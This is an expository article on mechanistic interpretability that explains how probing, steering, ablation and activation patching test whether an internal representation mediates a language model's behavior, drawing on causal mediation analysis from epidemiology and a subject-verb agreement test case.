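# Establishing that an internal representation mediates a model's behavior

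## How internal representations are read, changed and removed

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that explains a neural network's behavior by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers look for representations, which are patterns in those numbers that carry specific information, such as whether a noun is singular. Finding a representation doesn't show that the behavior depends on it. A representation mediates a behavior when, as the network normally runs, changing the input changes the representation, which in turn changes the output. Most evidence for mediation comes from a few procedures that read an internal state, change it, or remove part of it.

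English subject-verb agreement is a convenient test case for these procedures. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark for such methods, uses prompt pairs like "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". A competent language model continues the singular prompt with "is" and the plural one with "are". The prompts differ in a single word, and "senators" is a distractor, because a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the singular prompt wrong.

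### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. In Pythia-70m, a small open model popular in this kind of research, the vector has 512 entries. Each token position then has its own running vector, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers, six of them in Pythia-70m. Every layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a standard layer as two additions:

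h′ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and the notation omits some rescaling steps. An activation is any vector the network computes at one layer and position, whether the residual stream or the output of a single part. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the layers' contributions. This is why it makes sense to ask what one contribution did.

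Attn stands for a set of attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of that key's value vector the head copies into the current position. Only attention heads move information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It expands the vector to a larger size, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each dot product is that token's logit, a raw score, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

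For the verb to agree with "author", information about the noun's grammatical number has to travel from the second token to the last. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, proposed a plausible route and then tested it in Pythia-70m. In their proposal, the residual stream at the noun carries a marker for number, and an attention head at the final position matches the noun's key and copies a version of the marker to that position. The head's output matrix turns "singular noun" into something closer to "produce a singular verb", and the resulting vector has a large dot product with the stored vectors for "is", "has" and "does". When they removed plural markers from plural subject nouns, the model switched to singular verbs.

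A marker of this kind is usually a direction, a unit vector d in the space of activations. The dot product d·h measures how far an activation h extends along it. Suppose h = (4, 2) and d = (0.6, 0.8), so the dot product is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. If positive values correspond to singular subjects and negative values to plural ones, this activation indicates a singular subject. Researchers prefer directions to single entries of the activation vector ("neurons") because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

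### Fitting a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from an activation. To fit one for grammatical number, a researcher runs many singular and plural prompts through the model, saves the activation at one layer and position from each run, and trains a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for singular subjects and negative for plural ones. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on prompts held back from training. The vector w, scaled to length one, is a candidate direction. Another candidate is the average activation on singular prompts minus the average on plural prompts, which takes less computation because it needs no training.

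The probe only reads the model's activations, so it cannot affect which verb the model produces. The remaining procedures all edit the model's computation during a run, so they require a measure of the effect on the output.

### The logit difference

The usual measure for a prompt pair is the logit difference, the logit of one word minus the logit of another, which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, reports an edit to the prompt "The key next to the cabinets" that lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The logit of "is" minus the logit of "are" therefore fell from about 2.1 to about −4.3.

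Subtracting one logit from the other cancels any effect that is the same for both verbs. An edit that makes all verbs more likely raises both logits and leaves their difference unchanged, but it also raises the probability of "is", which would suggest an effect on number. Probability can also miss components that make the correct answer less likely, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out. The choice of metric can also change where a computation appears to happen. In experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that probability put more of the effect at the last token of the subject than logit difference did.

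A single verb pair is a narrow test. A direction that changes the probability of "is" relative to "are" might have to do with the present progressive ("is running") as much as with number, so Solinsky and Pakhomov scored 367 verb pairs, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up probability over a pool of about 1,100.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation while the model runs, changing h to h + αd. Every later layer then computes from the changed vector. With the invented numbers above and α = −7, the activation (4, 2) becomes (−0.2, −3.6), and its value along d drops from 4 to −3, which is on the plural side. The researcher chooses α, and the procedure doesn't keep the resulting activation within the range the model produces by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that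 some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

Schiffman used a variant that reflects the activation across its average along one direction, with a strength recalculated for each word. With this edit, GPT-2 Medium continued the opening of the Declaration of Independence with "that all men is created equal, that they is endowed". The same kind of edit caused agreement errors in all six models Schiffman tried, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. The errors also affected verbs that Schiffman had not used to find the direction.

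### Ablation

Ablation takes something out and looks for what breaks. The target can be a whole component, such as one head's output, or only the part of an activation that lies along d. Three versions differ in what goes in its place:

- Zero ablation sets the target to zero. For a direction, h becomes h − (d·h)d, which turns (4, 2) into (1.6, −1.2).
- Mean ablation substitutes the average over a set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning to a network whose activations may never be near it.
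- Resample ablation substitutes the value the target took on another input, for instance the plural prompt.

Only the last is sure to insert a value the model has actually computed. For example, the average activation over equal numbers of singular and plural prompts may fall between the two clusters, where no real prompt produces an activation.

In the agreement experiments, Schiffman ablated one direction in each of the six models. The score was the chance that a plural prompt produces a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular prompt does, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Intact models scored between 0.81 and 0.93. They scored between 0.10 and 0.24 with the direction removed, and at least 0.92 with everything except that direction removed. The prompts paired each subject with a second noun of the opposite number, and the activation left after removing the direction probably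 favored the verb that fits the second noun, which would explain why scores fell below 0.5 rather than to the level of guessing.

### Patching a whole component

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For the agreement pair, researchers first run the model on the plural prompt (the source run) and save its activations. They then run it on the singular prompt (the base run), but overwrite the activation at one chosen place, such as the output of one attention head at the final position, with the saved one. The remaining layers compute as usual, and the researchers compare the logit difference with that of the unedited base run. They repeat this for every other head, layer or position of interest.

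The choice of prompt pair determines what such a sweep can find. Both prompts here are in English, call for a verb next, and mention senators. A component that represents only those facts has much the same activation in both runs, so swapping it has little effect on the output. Patching therefore traces the *difference* between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates the components that process the landmark, while patching from the same sentence in Italian locates those that process the language. The result also depends on where the patch is made. After the last layer, only the final position affects the prediction, so patching "author" there has no effect, even if the prediction depended entirely on that position in earlier layers.

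Researchers usually call one prompt clean and the other corrupted; here, the singular prompt is the clean one. Noising, which is the same operation as resample ablation, patches corrupted activations into the clean run to see which ones break the preference for "is". Denoising patches clean activations into the corrupted run to see which ones restore that preference. The two methods can give different results for the same component because the rest of the network is in a different state in each. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) used denoising on one head at a time to compare agreement across languages.

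### Patching one direction

A whole activation carries much more than number. To swap only the part along d, replace the base activation with

h_base + (d·(h_source − h_base))d

The dot product measures how far apart the two runs are along d, and the formula moves the base activation by that amount. Suppose the invented activation (4, 2) comes from the singular prompt and (−1, −3) from the plural one. Their values along d are 4 and −3, so the difference is −7 and the patched activation is (−0.2, −3.6). This has the plural prompt's value along d and the singular prompt's value at right angles to d. Steering with α = −7 would give the same result, but the researcher chooses α in steering, whereas in patching the shift is calculated from the activations the model produces on real sentences.

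Arora and colleagues applied this formula to Pythia-70m on sentences of the "author near the senators" type, taking the best position in each layer and averaging over layers. Swapping the whole activation moved the logit difference toward the other verb by 4.96. Swapping only along the probe's direction moved it by 4.66, and only along the difference of averages by 4.20. Changing one dimension out of 512, the probe's direction, thus had nearly as large an effect as swapping the full vector, and multiplied the odds of the other verb by about 100.

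They also tried a random direction, which moved the logit difference by 0.01. This comparison is meant to check whether any change to the activation would have affected the verb. But the random edit was also much smaller, because the formula swaps only the component along the given direction, and in 512 dimensions the gap between two activations along a random direction is typically about 4 percent of their full distance. A matched random control makes the same edit along random directions, scaled to the same size as the edit under test. For steering, this means keeping α and replacing d with random directions. If the random edits flip the verb as often as the edit under test, the test gives no evidence that the chosen direction has a special effect on the verb.

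### Training a subspace with DAS

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction by optimizing the swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it in a general form. The researcher first states a hypothesis, for example that a single variable for the subject's number determines the verb. The method then rotates the activation into new coordinates, replaces the first few in a base run with those from a source run, rotates back, and completes the base run. The hypothesis predicts the output after each swap, such as "are" when the number comes from the plural prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make that output more likely, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures how often the swap gives the predicted output on new pairs of prompts. With one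 coordinate, DAS reduces to learning d in the formula above. A probe is trained to predict the label, whereas DAS is trained on the change in the model's output, so it specifically searches for a direction with a large effect on that output.

### Presence, influence and use

Solinsky and Pakhomov found that these kinds of evidence can disagree sharply in Pythia-70m. They decomposed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a short list of active features. One feature, in the fifth layer's MLP output, passed all their tests of influence. Switching it on at the final token of sentences like "The dog that the woman sees" strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs. In unedited runs, however, its value tracked the grammatical number of the embedded noun, "woman", and the model did not use it to match the main verb to "dog". They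 also found that some features elsewhere in the model mark nouns as plural but have no effect on the verb, though a probe could still use them.

Further evidence is needed to show that the unedited model uses a representation, because a successful probe shows only that information is present and successful steering shows only that editing the representation can change the model's behavior.

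## The difference between influencing a behavior and mediating it

An internal variable influences a behavior if setting it to some value changes the output, and steering experiments test for this. Mediation also depends on which values the variable takes when the model runs normally, and a steering experiment can succeed even if no one has examined those values.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

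Epidemiologists faced this problem first. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients, who then take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. A trial that assigns the drug at random measures the drug's total effect, but not how much of that effect comes through the aspirin. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) had already shown that such a trial cannot separate a drug's direct effect from its indirect effect without special assumptions, even if every patient receives both the drug and the placebo in turn.

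To state the problem exactly, let a be the clean input and a′ the corrupted one, such as the singular and plural prompts about the author and the senators. M is an internal variable, and M(a) is its value in an ordinary run on a. Y is the output measure, here the logit difference between "is" and "are", and Y(a) is its value in an ordinary run on a. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output of a run on a in which M takes the value it would have had on a′. Four differences matter, and researchers usually average each over many prompt pairs:

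- The total effect, TE = Y(a) − Y(a′), is the change in output when the whole input changes.
- The natural indirect effect, NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), is what the clean run loses when only M reverts to its corrupted-input value.
- The pure indirect effect, PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), is what the corrupted run gains when only M takes its clean-input value.
- The pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), is the change in output when everything except M responds to the new input.

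The natural indirect effect (NIE) and the pure direct effect (PDE) add up to the total effect, because the term Y(a, M(a′)) cancels. The pure indirect effect (PIE) also adds up to the total effect when combined with Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)), the direct effect with M held at its clean value. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that, in patching, noising measures the NIE and denoising measures the PIE.

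The names vary between papers. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the PIE as defined here, because it starts from the reference input and changes only the mediator. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace the word "pure" to Robins and Greenland, and use "natural indirect effect" only for the version that starts from the clean input.

The two indirect effects can differ greatly. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Withholding aspirin during treatment would prevent the recovery, so NIE equals the whole effect. If giving the patient aspirin without the drug does nothing for the disease, PIE is zero. The difference between NIE and PIE is the interaction between the drug and the aspirin.

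If a researcher sets M to some value m during a run on a, the influence of that change is Y(a, m) − Y(a), and m can be anything. For mediation, m has to be the value that the other input would produce. The mediated share is NIE or PIE divided by TE, and it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Pearl cites a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents some cases, because it prevents pregnancies and pregnancy raises the risk. If the direct effect were +3 and the indirect effect −2, the total would be +1 and the share passing through pregnancy would be −200 percent. It is safer to report the effects alongside any share.

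Pearl calls an effect "controlled" when the investigator sets the value of the mediator, M, and "natural" when M has the value it would have taken without intervention. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2022), a guide for applied researchers, states that "There are no controlled indirect effects." Fixing M blocks the route through M, but there is no variable we could fix to block only the direct route. So even if we know what happens at every setting of M, we can't determine the indirect effect without also knowing the values M actually takes on the two inputs being compared.

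In medicine, Y(a, M(a′)) is nearly impossible to observe. A researcher would have to learn how much aspirin a patient takes without the drug, then go back and give the same patient, in the same condition, the drug and exactly that dose of aspirin. Nguyen and colleagues place this outcome in a "completely imaginary world". In a neural network, researchers can measure it with one run of activation patching, because they can rerun the same model on both inputs and overwrite any of its activations.

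Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this framework to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They measured bias in GPT-2 models as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". For example, the ratio was about 0.14 after "The nurse said that" and about 13.1 after "The man said that". They defined effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To get a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it had in the "man" prompt, and measured the proportional change in the ratio. This is a PIE under Pearl's definition. They did the same for attention heads, using sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest.

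### A network with three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes a number x and computes three hidden neurons, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x. The output is 2·h2 + h3, which always equals x. Neuron h1 has no connection to the output. Neuron h2 has a strong connection to the output but receives nothing from the input.

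Let the clean input be x = 5 and the corrupted input x = 1. The outputs are 5 and 1, so the total effect is 4. Steering h2 by adding 2 to it during the run on x = 1 changes the output to 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as the clean output. Someone who saw only this experiment might well conclude that h2 carries x to the output.

Patching gives a different result. Since h2 is 0 on both inputs, copying it from one run into the other changes nothing, so its NIE and PIE are both 0. Copying h3 = 5 into the run on x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 5, so the PIE of h3 is 4. Copying h3 = 1 into the run on x = 5 lowers the output from 5 to 1, so its NIE is also 4. Both equal the full difference in output between the two inputs, so the whole effect of x passes through h3.

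| Neuron | Value at x = 1 | Value at x = 5 | Change in output from adding 2 | NIE and PIE | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| h3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 100% |

The same edit changes the output twice as much at h2 as at h3, so ranking the neurons by steering effect would put h2 first, even though it mediates nothing.

This network is linear, so each neuron's indirect effect is the distance the input moves the neuron times the change in output per unit of the neuron. That gives 4 × 0 = 0 for h1, 0 × 2 = 0 for h2 and 4 × 1 = 4 for h3. A probe can detect that the first factor isn't zero, and steering measures the second. Together they don't establish that a direction mediates the behavior, since swapping a direction that mixes h1 and h2 can have the same effect as swapping h3.

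A matched random control also wouldn't reveal that h2 isn't a mediator. If the network had 497 more neurons with no connection to the output, adding 2 along a random direction would typically move the output by about 0.2, while adding 2 to h2 would move it by 4. The control correctly shows that h2 has an unusually large effect on the output, but x never produces that effect through h2. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports such controls for real models. Steering along the average difference between activations on contrasting prompts produced a mean gain of 0.124 toward the intended behavior. The gain stayed near zero for three kinds of control: random directions of equal size, directions fitted to shuffled labels, and directions that disrupted unrelated prompts by the same amount. The paper concludes that the effect is specific to the learned direction, but adds that the direction need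 not be a unique mechanistic representation of the behavior.

Makelov and colleagues call h2 dormant, meaning that it can change the output but doesn't vary across the inputs under study. Here it is dormant for every x, but in a language model, a direction that stays constant across agreement sentences may vary a great deal across arithmetic problems and might mediate something there. Anyone claiming mediation therefore has to state which inputs the claim covers.

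### Four claims about one representation

When researchers write that a model "represents" or "encodes" grammatical number along a direction d, they may mean any of four things:

1. Number is decodable: a probe can predict it from the activation.
2. The verb is susceptible to edits: changing the value along d changes which verb the model prefers.
3. The verb naturally depends on d: in unedited runs, changing the subject's number changes the value along d, and that changes the verb.
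4. The value along d has the stated content, which is grammatical number and not something that merely accompanies it.

Decodability and susceptibility are independent. In the small network, x can be decoded perfectly from h1, which has no influence, and not at all from h2, which has a lot. Solinsky and Pakhomov's results in Pythia-70m show the same independence in a language model. A model may also make little use of a property that can be decoded well from it. The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much the task depended on the property, and other work in which probes achieved high accuracy even on random labels.

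Natural dependence implies the weaker claims, at least for the inputs tested, because a variable has a nonzero indirect effect only if its value differs between the two inputs and that difference changes the output.

Even then, the label can be wrong. "Author" and "authors" differ in number, but also in a final "s". A component that responded only to the "s" could mediate the entire effect on these prompts, and patching would give it a perfect score. A researcher who labeled it "plural" would discover the mistake only with pairs like "child" and "children". Similarly, Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can recover either one separately from that data. Testing what a component represents therefore requires inputs that separate the candidate meanings. Even with such inputs, several directions may fit the evidence equally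 well.

Published papers often leave it unclear whether they are claiming that a representation influences a behavior or mediates it. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the strength of the wording with that of the evidence. For roughly half, the wording could suggest more than the method had shown. That figure depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal, which an author may not have intended. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's young terminology, not to unreliable findings.

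### A control handle and a causal variable

The comparison in that study rests on a hierarchy of causal questions due to Pearl. Joshi and colleagues illustrate its three levels with a model that refuses some requests:

- Association: do certain activations go together with refusal? A probe can answer this. In symbols, p(y | h) differs from p(y), where h is the activation and y is whether the model refuses.
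- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? This concerns p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" means that the researcher sets h to the value h̃ and lets the rest of the computation run.
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, which the model answered when it should have refused, what change to the activations would have produced a refusal?

Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. For instance, an activation may be associated with refusal only because an earlier layer affects both.

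Steering belongs to the second level. If adding αv to an activation makes refusals more frequent as α grows, Joshi and colleagues accept that v is a control handle, something that reliably moves the behavior. This doesn't establish the usual conclusion that v is the model's refusal variable, which would mean that the model's own computation uses v to determine whether to refuse. The vector may combine several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the edit may work through a shortcut that the normal computation doesn't take. Barez and colleagues likewise treat steering results as evidence of causal influence but not by themselves an explanation of the mechanism.

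Joshi and colleagues list what would narrow the gap: the vector should keep working on other kinds of prompts, its effect should be confined to the concept in question, and, ideally, edits along it should combine with the model's other computations as a causal model of the task predicts. Neuron h2 shows why the last requirement matters most. Adding 2 to it raises the output by exactly 4 for every x and disturbs nothing else, so it would do well on transfer and specificity. Only a comparison with the network's own computation, in which h2 never changes, shows that it doesn't carry x.

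The paper also assigns activation patching to the second level, which seems too strict for some uses. A counterfactual question about a patient requires inferring hidden facts about that patient, such as how they would have responded to another dose. A transformer has no such hidden facts. The prompt and the weights determine every activation, apart from any randomness in sampling words, so rerunning a prompt with one activation replaced does show what the model would have produced. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. However, calling an activation "the refusal variable" is a claim about what it represents, which no rerun can establish.

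### The pragmatic objection

Some researchers think a method can be useful without this much support. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the company's mechanistic interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the eventual goal. It also advises trying simple methods such as prompting, steering and probing first, and designing new ones only if those fail.

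Pragmatists object that if a steering vector makes a model refuse dangerous requests, works on prompts that were not used to find it, and leaves the model's other abilities intact, proving mediation would not change the decision to use it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and a randomized trial can show that a drug helps without any theory of its mechanism. Pragmatists also argue that results are easier to check than mechanisms. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately with features that do not correspond to anything the model uses, whereas failure on a well-chosen proxy task is hard to explain away. The pragmatists can also point to successes. Joshi and colleagues, who disagree with them, cite steering vectors that induce refusal and extracted concepts that helped chess grandmasters play better.

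They reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal. They list cases where this went wrong: edits to a model's stored facts that came undone when someone rephrased the question, steering vectors that were miscalibrated on unfamiliar prompts, and probes that failed when the data changed. They argue that users who know which assumption a method relies on can check it before deployment and know what kind of failure to expect if it doesn't hold.

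These failures show that methods break on new data, but the reply also needs evidence that a test of mediation would have predicted them. The paper concedes that its framework has not yet been shown to predict failures. A pragmatist can also answer that developers can find such failures by testing on new prompts. This works when developers can sample the situations they care about, but sometimes they can't, for example when they want to know how a model will behave in circumstances that no evaluation has reproduced. They then have to extrapolate from what they know of the model's computation, and a proxy score alone gives them little basis for doing so.

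### What each purpose requires

To control a behavior, a developer only needs a representation that influences it. A developer who steers a model toward refusing has to know what the edit does on the relevant prompts and what side effects it has, but not whether the unedited model ever refuses by that route. By this standard, neuron h2 is a good way to control the small network. Influence is also enough for removing a behavior, but a representation that can be used to produce a behavior may not work for removing it. For example, setting h2 to zero does nothing because it is already zero.

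Explaining why the model behaves as it does requires evidence of mediation, because the explanation is about the unedited model. "The output is 5 because h2 is high" is false on every normal run, even if steering h2 reliably changes the output. If the explanation uses a word such as "refusal" or "plural", it also requires evidence about what the representation encodes.

A monitor that reads a variable and raises an alarm when its value suggests bad behavior may need only a correlation. In the small network, h1 perfectly predicts the output despite having no effect on it. But if further training cut the connection from x to h3, the output would always be 0, while h1 would still follow x and trigger false alarms. A monitor on h3 would remain accurate because h3 would also drop to 0. Mediation therefore matters when a monitor has to keep working after the inputs or the model change. Even then,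 a monitor on one mediator can miss a behavior that has several, because the behavior can occur through the others.

Predicting behavior on new inputs also requires knowing how those inputs affect the variable. For x = 7, h3 will be 7 and so will the output. The steering results for h2 are accurate, but they can't be used to predict this output, because h2 is 0 for every input. Predicting the effects of changing the system raises the same issue. Pearl imagines a manufacturer who wants to know whether a reformulated drug that doesn't cause headaches would still work. The manufacturer can't learn this from trials that give every patient the same dose of aspirin, because patients will still take different amounts for headaches unrelated to the drug. The manufacturer needs the natural direct effect, which is the benefit that would remain if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would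 have without the drug. To predict how much of a behavior will remain after training removes one internal pathway, a developer needs the corresponding quantity for the model.

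## Assumptions needed to infer mediation from an intervention

Epidemiologists cannot observe Y(a, M(a′)), which combines two treatments in one person, so they infer its average from people who each received one treatment. This inference is valid only under certain assumptions. A quantity is identified if the available evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Activation patching makes some of the usual assumptions unnecessary, but a claim about mediation in a network still depends on others.

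### The assumptions in studies of people

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, work through an experiment by the political scientists Nelson, Clawson and Oxley. The experimenters randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two newscasts, identical except for the last story, about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One version treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order version rated public order as more important (5.43 on average, against 4.75) and tolerated the Klan's speeches and rallies less (2.59 against 3.13, a difference that could be chance). The hypothesis was that they became less tolerant because they cared more about order. Random assignment can't settle this, because the experimenters randomized the newscast and not the attitude.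 To attribute part of the drop in tolerance to the attitude, a researcher has to assume four things:

- Consistency: a person's outcome depends on which treatment they received, but not on how they came to receive it or on what other people received. Vaccination violates this, because one person's vaccination protects others. The mediator has to meet the same condition. If people act differently on an attitude they formed themselves than on one an experimenter induced, setting the mediator to m has no single result.
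- Positivity: every kind of person has some chance of receiving each treatment and of having each relevant value of the mediator. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a care program, taught partly in group sessions, for people with bipolar disorder and a chronic illness. If patients with limited mobility can never attend, the data contain nothing about how the program would affect them.
- No unmeasured confounding: no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and mediator, both treatment and outcome, or both mediator and outcome. Patients who already use medical care well might be likelier to join the program and to use care well afterwards, and healthier patients might be likelier to join and to report a good quality of life. Randomizing enrollment would solve both problems, but it would not remove confounding between mediator and outcome. In the Klan experiment, conservative students may care more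 about public order and in some cases also sympathize more with the Klan, which would hide part of any negative effect of the attitude on tolerance.
- Cross-world independence: among similar people, Y(a, m) is unrelated to M(a′). Miles, Kanki and colleagues (2015), in *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect*, studied how much of the effect of HIV treatment in Nigeria passes through patients' adherence to their medication. Here the assumption means that how a patient would fare on one treatment, at a given level of adherence, is unrelated to how well that patient would have adhered to the other.

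No experiment can check or enforce cross-world independence, since no patient can take both treatments from the same starting point, yet the average of Y(a, M(a′)) can depend heavily on it. Suppose half of all patients would adhere to treatment a′, half would recover on treatment a if they adhered to it, and half would recover on a if they didn't. If adherence to a′ is independent of recovery on a at each level of adherence, the average is 0.5. Without that assumption, the bounds that Miles and colleagues extend allow any value from 0 to 1. The average would be 1 if the patients who would adhere to a′ were exactly those who would recover on a when they adhere, and the rest were exactly those who would recover on a when they don't.

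Imai and colleagues combine most of these conditions into one, sequential ignorability. Let T be the treatment (0 or 1) and X a set of recorded characteristics that the treatment doesn't affect. For all t and t′, and all values m and x, they require

{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X = x

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X = x

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "among people with". They also require positivity, 0 < Pr(T = t | X = x) and 0 < p(M(t) = m | T = t, X = x). According to the top line, treatment is as good as random among people with the same characteristics. The line below it makes the same demand of the mediator among people who also received the same treatment. Since t and t′ can differ, it covers the cross-world case as well.

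Under these conditions, Imai and colleagues prove that ordinary data determine the average indirect effect. For a mediator with separate levels it is

δ(t) = Σₓ Σₘ E[Y | m, t, x] · {p(m | T = 1, x) − p(m | T = 0, x)} · p(x)

If T = 1 is the clean input, δ(1) is the NIE and δ(0) is the PIE. As an invented example that ignores X, suppose the public-order newscast raises the share of students who put order first from 40 to 60 percent. Among students who watched it, tolerance averages 2 for those who put order first and 3.5 for the rest. Then δ(1) = 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 3.5 = −0.3. The calculation doesn't use any student's response to the newscast they didn't watch, because the assumptions allow other students' responses to be used instead. Imai and colleagues stress that nobody can test sequential ignorability directly, even in a randomized experiment, so they also analyze how much confounding would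 overturn the result.

### What changes in a network

Confounding is the easiest problem to remove in a network. The experimenter chooses the prompts, so no hidden factor can influence both that choice and the model's output. Overwriting an activation also stops its usual causes from affecting it. If a researcher only correlates activations with outputs on ordinary text, confounding remains possible because the topic of the text could affect both.

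The cross-world assumption is also unnecessary. Since the prompt determines every activation, M(a′) and Y(a, m) are fixed numbers for any one prompt pair, and Miles and colleagues' bounds shrink to a single point when either quantity is fixed. Some researchers still make the assumption. *CausalPrune* (2026), which applies mediation analysis to the image tokens of vision-language models, defends it by arguing that the text tokens block confounding and that the model's noise terms are independent. The paper then uses the assumption to write the total effect as the pure direct effect plus the pure indirect effect. Independence doesn't justify that step, because the sum leaves out the interaction. For Pearl's patient, who takes aspirin only when on the drug and needs both to recover, both terms are zero although the total effect is a full recovery.

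Positivity fails, but patching doesn't rely on it. An activation takes only one value on a given prompt, so the data contain no runs on that prompt with a different value, and Imai and colleagues' formula has nothing to average. Patching creates the missing combination by inserting an activation from one run into another. The drawback is that a network returns a number even for a combination that never occurs naturally, so the researcher doesn't get the warning that a missing estimate would give in a study of people.

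Consistency holds for a whole component because later layers receive only the numbers in its activation, which have the same effect whether an earlier layer or a researcher put them there. The assumption is less certain to hold for a concept such as honesty, which a researcher can change in many ways.

### What splicing leaves open

A swap along a direction d shows that grammatical number mediates the verb only if d represents grammatical number. The method used to find variables can affect which ones seem to exist. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite work by Leask and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, so an effect attributed to a feature may depend on the autoencoder's size.

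The edit also has to be specified exactly, because different edits that fit the same description can have different effects. "Lower the patient's weight" is a vague treatment, since dieting and surgery can affect health differently even for the same weight loss. "Raise honesty" is vague in the same way. A researcher could add a vector at one layer or at all of them, at the last token or at every token, or could copy activations from a prompt that asks for an honest answer. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) steered SOLAR-10.7B toward writing verse in three ways, using the same ranking of attention heads each time. Adding the difference between average activations on verse and prose prompts succeeded 46 percent of the time, averaged over many settings. Overwriting the activations with a scaled average from verse prompts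 succeeded 13 percent of the time, and a trained edit never succeeded.

Inferring mediation also requires assuming that the network could reach the edited state on some real input, and that the edit doesn't activate a normally inactive route to the output. Steering can violate both assumptions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of interpretability, notes that steering can change even activations that are the same for every possible input, such as neuron h2's.

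The output measure has to capture the behavior. If a model answers multiple-choice questions about social norms, steering toward "acceptable" may instead favor the letter that stood for "acceptable" when the researcher computed the direction. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests for this by assigning the letter labels to different answers, then checking whether steering shifts the score more toward the old label positions or toward the intended meaning. Without changing the labels, a researcher would get the same score in both cases.

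Finally, the prompts have to represent the population that the claim covers. An indirect effect averaged over 50 prompt pairs is exact for those pairs, and any wider conclusion is an extrapolation. One of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' tasks was to make models criticize a user's work even if the user said they loved it. On the original prompts, steering a random 3 percent of attention heads could succeed every time. On a separate set of prompts in which experts shared their opinions, the best combination of heads and steering method for each model succeeded only 10 to 30 percent of the time.

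### Effects along a single path

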